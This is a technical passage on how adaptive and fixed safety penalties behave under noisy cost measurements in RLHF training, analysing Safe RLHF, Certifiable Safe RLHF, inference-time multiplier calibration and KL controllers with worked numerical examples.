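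Their algorithm updates a stored multiplier with ordinary steps, but trains the model on an anticipated multiplier, which is the stored one with its latest step added again. When neither is clipped at zero, the anticipated multiplier follows the formula above. The fivefold variance therefore applies to the penalty the model trains on, while the stored multiplier carries only the ordinary noise.

They prove that the error of the *current* model and multipliers, with no averaging over the run, shrinks to at most a constant fraction $\rho<1$ of its previous value with each update. The error is the KL divergence between the best model and the current one, plus the squared distance of the multipliers from their correct values. The result assumes that some model meets every constraint by some margin, that all scores are bounded, and that the starting model gives every response at least some minimum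 probability $p_{\min}$. It also assumes that each update finds the exact optimum over all possible distributions of responses, which no neural network can do.

The guaranteed rate can be slow. With one constraint, scores no larger than 1, and $\beta=0.05$, the suggested step sizes give a $\rho$ of at least 0.984, so the bound takes at least 42 updates to halve.

A second result covers models with parameters, such as neural networks, and shows convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the error in each policy update, including sampling error. However, the multiplier's update uses the exact expected cost, so the theorem does not cover noisy safety measurements. With constant step sizes, such noise would almost certainly add a residual error that more training would not remove.

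Even the policy part of the bound is too loose to use. It grows as $\sqrt{1/p_{\min}}$ or faster, and $p_{\min}$ is at most one divided by the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible responses of only ten tokens. The result explains why optimism can stop the swinging, but a developer can't use it to predict how close a real model will end up.

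Li and colleagues also tested the method on a toy problem with one prompt, two responses and exact expectations. The optimistic version converged, while the ordinary one kept oscillating. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the ordinary version became less safe.

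The experiment used step sizes deliberately chosen to be large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. It is therefore good evidence that optimistic updates tolerate larger steps, but weak evidence that they beat ordinary updates with a well-chosen step size. The reward and cost models that guided training also scored the results, so errors in those models would not show up in the scores.

The experiment also departed from the theory by applying the optimistic step to $\log\lambda$. This keeps $\lambda$ positive without clipping, but it does not remove the bias from noise, because an upward error in $\log\lambda$ raises $\lambda$ by more than an equal downward error lowers it. If the accumulated noise in $\log\lambda$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, $\lambda$ is on average 13% higher than it would be without noise.

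## Noisy safety signals in language-model training

Li and colleagues updated the logarithm of the multiplier, as Dai and colleagues had done in Safe RLHF. Some later methods reuse that update loop, and others try to avoid it.

### A limit on an average score

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and also labelled each response safe or unsafe. The researchers trained the reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and the cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. A positive score from the cost model classifies a response as unsafe, and a negative score classifies it as safe.

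The loop limits the average of these scores rather than the share above zero. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. Four responses scoring −5 and one scoring +5 average −3, so a model could meet even the stricter limit with one unsafe response in five. Every response contributes to the average, which is an advantage when harm is rare. Most batches then have a flag rate of zero, but the average still changes as responses become more or less risky.

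The software estimates average cost with a moving average of the cost model's outputs. This probably helps less than it seems to, because the multiplier has only an integral term and filtering its input removes damping. The effect is small if the average covers only a few updates.

### Updating the logarithm

Write $e_k$ for the average cost minus the limit. The multiplier update is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,e_k .$$

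This makes the gain depend on the multiplier. For small steps, $\lambda$ changes by about $\alpha\lambda^2e_k$, so the loop reacts 100 times as strongly at $\lambda=10$ as at $\lambda=1$. The reciprocal $1/\lambda$ behaves like a running total, falling by about $\alpha e_k$ per update.

In the third round, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the multiplier started at 1. If the average cost had stayed one unit above the limit, the multiplier would have grown like this:

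| Updates | Logarithmic update | Ordinary update with a gain of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 27 | 176 | 2.1 |

The published settings list no cap on the multiplier, so either violations never lasted this long or the code had a cap. Dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ limits the size of the model's steps, but at $\lambda=18$ the cost already has 95% of the weight, so the model learns little from the reward.

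The same arithmetic makes the loop slow to react after a long period of compliance. If the cost stays one unit below the limit for 100 updates, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.2. It then takes about 100 updates with the cost one unit above the limit to return to 1. An ordinary multiplier would have stopped at zero and would need only 25 such updates to return to 1.

Noise also does more harm when the multiplier is high. Suppose accumulated noise shifts $1/\lambda$ by 0.1 in either direction. A multiplier of 1 then becomes 0.91 or 1.11, but a multiplier of 5 becomes 3.3 or 10.

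One detail of the method works well. Safe RLHF also has a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If this penalty were part of the reward alone, dividing by $1+\lambda$ would weaken it whenever the multiplier rose. Dai and colleagues put half of it in the reward and half in the cost. The combined objective is then

$$\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL},$$

so the pull towards the starting model, which helps to damp the loop, doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

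### What the multiplier did

Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier and the smoothed cost for the first round. They report that the multiplier was smaller when the model met the constraint, which kept the model from sacrificing helpfulness for harmlessness. The loop is supposed to work this way, but we can't tell from one run how much of the multiplier's movement came from noise.

They also compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did.

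This result is a little surprising because, if the adaptive run had settled, a fixed weight equal to its final multiplier would have the same resting point. The advantage may come from changing the weight during training, from gaps between the fixed weights tested, or from runs that stopped before they settled.

On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that the crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5% over the three rounds. The drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because between rounds the team also collected new attack prompts, had people label fresh responses, and retrained both scoring models.

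*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. It keeps the logarithmic update, the moving average and the division by $1+\lambda$, so it has the same uneven gain.

### A very fast multiplier becomes a fixed penalty

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, made the loop faster by taking several steps on the multiplier for every step on the model, while keeping the multiplier within a fixed range. They used this algorithm to train Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, on 10,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data. The combined objective fell and then levelled off, but reward and cost could still have been moving in opposite directions, so this doesn't show that the multiplier settled or that the model met its limit. Their convergence theorem also requires an objective that curves downward in the multiplier,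 so it doesn't cover the ordinary Lagrangian, which is linear in the multiplier.

Because it is a straight line, the fast multiplier has a simple limiting case. If it could settle completely before each step of the model, it would go to its cap $\Lambda$ when the cost was above the limit and to zero when it was below:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda}\lambda\,(J_C-d)=\Lambda\,\max(0,\,J_C-d).$$

Pandit and colleagues use the right-hand side as the penalty in Certifiable Safe RLHF, with the weight $\Lambda$ fixed at 20. They chose it to avoid the instability of an adapting multiplier. Because no multiplier is stored, the penalty can't build up during a violation and cause an overshoot afterwards. A fixed weight also limits how far a biased cost model can push the penalty.

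But the feedback loop remains, because the penalty still depends on the measured cost. The penalty jumps from nothing to full strength at the limit, like a heater switched on and off by a thermostat. A strong penalty can push the cost well below the limit before it switches off, so the cost can still swing.

### Noise decides when the penalty acts

The algorithm can't observe the true average cost, so it applies the penalty whenever the average over a minibatch exceeds the limit. In the running example, the limit is 2% and a minibatch has 400 responses, so the penalty applies when nine or more are flagged. A flagged response is therefore penalised only if at least eight of the other 399 are flagged too.

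Suppose it takes an average multiplier of 2 to stop the model's flag rate from rising. With a weight of 20, flagged responses need to be penalised only a tenth of the time. The flag rate settles where chance produces that proportion:

| Fixed weight | Share of flagged responses penalised | Flag rate where the model settles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 40% | 1.8% |
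| 4 | 50% | 1.9% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 2.6% |
| below 2 | 100% | keeps rising |

An integral controller would settle at 2%, but the fixed penalty settles at a level that depends on the weight and the amount of noise. With 1,600 responses per batch, a weight of 20 would give 1.6% instead of 1.2%. The penalty on a flagged response is also uneven, at 20 in some batches and zero in the rest.

Pandit and colleagues used smaller batches, training on four GPUs with four prompts each and accumulating eight minibatches per update. The switch could be based on an average over anywhere from four to 128 responses, depending on how the code computes it.

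Their cost model outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1, but their settings list the limit as −0.4 or −0.5. If those limits are taken literally, every batch is over the limit and the penalty never switches off. The method is then the same as penalizing cost with a fixed weight, as Dai and colleagues did in their comparison, and noise cannot switch the penalty on or off.

More likely, the minus sign is a convention and the limit is 0.4 or 0.5. Suppose the limit is 0.4, the true average is 0.3, and the cost model scores each response close to 0 or 1. A batch of four would then trigger the penalty by chance 35% of the time, a batch of 16 about 18%, and a batch of 128 less than 1%.

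### What the guarantee requires

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If the reward's absolute value never exceeds $R$ and training finds the best possible model for the penalised objective, the violation is at most $R/\lambda$. The theorem doesn't cover sampling noise. The published settings use a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 20 and clip scores at 50, so the bound is 2.5, but the cost can't exceed 1. The proof also implicitly assumes that rewards can't be negative, and without that assumption the bound doubles.

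A standard result is more encouraging. In well-behaved problems with penalties of this kind, if the weight exceeds the correct multiplier, the optimum meets the limit exactly. But that multiplier still has to be found, which was the purpose of the adaptive loop.

Pandit and colleagues chose their weight by experiment. With a weight of 30, every response they plotted was on the safe side of the limit, but many became much less helpful. With a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards) remained unsafe. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight depends on the task, as it did for Tessler and colleagues' robots.

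### Fixed and adaptive penalties compared

The most useful experiment changes the penalty and the cost model separately. Pandit and colleagues trained a model for each of the four combinations and had people judge one response per prompt. One set of prompts was their own, and the other was JailbreakBench, a public collection from which they used 200 prompts:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
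|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Adaptive | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Fixed | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty did better with both cost models. On JailbreakBench, it led by 10.5 points (about two standard errors) with the Safe RLHF cost model and by 20.5 points (more than five standard errors) with the new one. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, ranked the four models in the same order. The models with the fixed penalty were also more often both safe and helpful, so they didn't become safe merely by refusing.

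This is good evidence that the fixed penalty produced a better model in these runs, but much weaker evidence that the adaptive penalty did worse because it oscillated. The fixed version gives the cost a weight of 20 and doesn't divide by $1+\lambda$, so it may have done better because it penalized the cost more strongly. The comparison covers only the finished models, not how the cost or the multiplier changed during training. Comparing several runs of the fixed penalty with several runs of an adaptive multiplier allowed to reach 20 would separate the two explanations.

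### Calculating the weight in advance

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the multiplier instead of adapting it. Its method uses the score $r-\lambda c$ to choose between sampled responses, without changing the model's parameters.

The calculation relies on the KL penalty. For a given multiplier, the best possible model has a known formula:

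$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the expected cost of $\pi_\lambda$ at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by $\beta$. Because the cost only ever moves one way, a binary search finds the multiplier at which it meets the limit. The software samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts from the unchanged model, and reweights them to estimate the cost at each candidate $\lambda$.

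The formula also shows how sensitive a language model can be to its multiplier. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the cost is 1 for a flagged response and 0 otherwise, and all prompts are equally risky. Raising the multiplier by 0.1 then divides the odds of a flagged response by $e$, or about 2.7. If the correct multiplier gives a flag rate of 2%, a multiplier that is 0.1 too high gives 0.7%, and one that is 0.1 too low gives 5.3%. These are the rates after training has fully adapted to the new multiplier, so brief errors matter much less than lasting ones.

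The flag rate also responds less to the multiplier as harm gets rarer. For a yes-or-no cost, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the flag rate, so a small change in the multiplier shifts the flag rate about 20 times as much when it is 2% as when it is 0.1%. A gain that works at the start of a run may therefore be far too low near a strict limit.

Calculating the multiplier from a frozen model helps when measurements are noisy, because all the samples come from the same model and taking more of them reduces the noise without adding lag. The noise can still be large. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a response with a reward 0.5 higher than another counts about 150 times as much, so a few samples can determine the estimate. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that the multiplier may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those the model receives in use.

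The approach worked best with best-of-N sampling, which generates several complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The reported results approached those of methods that retrain the model. The same calculation could set a sensible starting multiplier for a training run, though later drift would still require feedback.

### Clipping the error before acting on it

A feedback loop from 2019 limits its reaction in a simpler way. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adjusted the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty so that the divergence from the starting model stayed near a target. At each update,

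$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}-1,\;-0.2,\;0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

The controller expresses the error as a fraction of the target and limits it to 20% in either direction. The penalty can therefore change by at most 2% per update, however extreme the measurement. A divergence ten times the target has the same effect as one 20% above it. Doubling the penalty takes at least 35 updates.

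This rule is integral control applied to the logarithm of the penalty. With it, the multiplier that reached 176 after 27 updates in the earlier example would have reached at most 1.7, but the rule responds slowly to real jumps.

Clipping the error is less harmful than clipping the multiplier at zero, because it limits both positive and negative errors. If the noise is symmetric, clipping the error causes almost no bias. Flag counts aren't quite symmetric, but with a 2% limit and 400 responses, the same rule would hold the true rate at about 2.04%.

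Clipping fails for rare harms because it discards the size of the rare large measurements, which is needed to make the average correct. Suppose the limit is 0.1%. A batch of 400 with no flags is 100% below the limit, and a batch with one flag is 150% above it, so clipping turns every measurement into −20% or +20%. The penalty then settles where about half of all batches contain a flag, which happens at a true rate of 0.18%.

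Later methods have mostly kept the KL penalty and dropped the controller. Dai and colleagues used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 in all three rounds. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues at Meta also fixed $\beta$, at 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. *DAPO* (2025), a method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models to reason, removes the KL penalty. These are only a few examples, and companies may use other settings in models they haven't described.

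### What developers have published

Two companies have described how they combined safety scores with other rewards, and neither description includes a multiplier based on a flag rate. For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety score replaced the helpfulness score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15. This rule applies to each response separately, regardless of how many others in the batch are unsafe.

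Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, graded responses against written rules and added the result to the ordinary reward. They fitted the rule weights before reinforcement learning and then left them fixed. Dai and colleagues also cite OpenAI and Anthropic reports that describe using adversarial safety prompts in training. Those prompts affect what the model is trained on, but their use doesn't show how either company sets its penalties.

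The documented feedback loops come from research experiments. None involves a company adjusting a penalty based on a classifier's flag rate while training a commercial model. The lack of such examples is weak evidence that companies don't do this, because they publish few details of their training runs.

Developers can also adjust training settings by hand between runs, in response to safety measurements. Dai and colleagues did this when they tightened the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round and raised $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.04. Adjustments this infrequent can each draw on thousands of human labels, so measurement noise matters much less, but they can't correct problems during a run.
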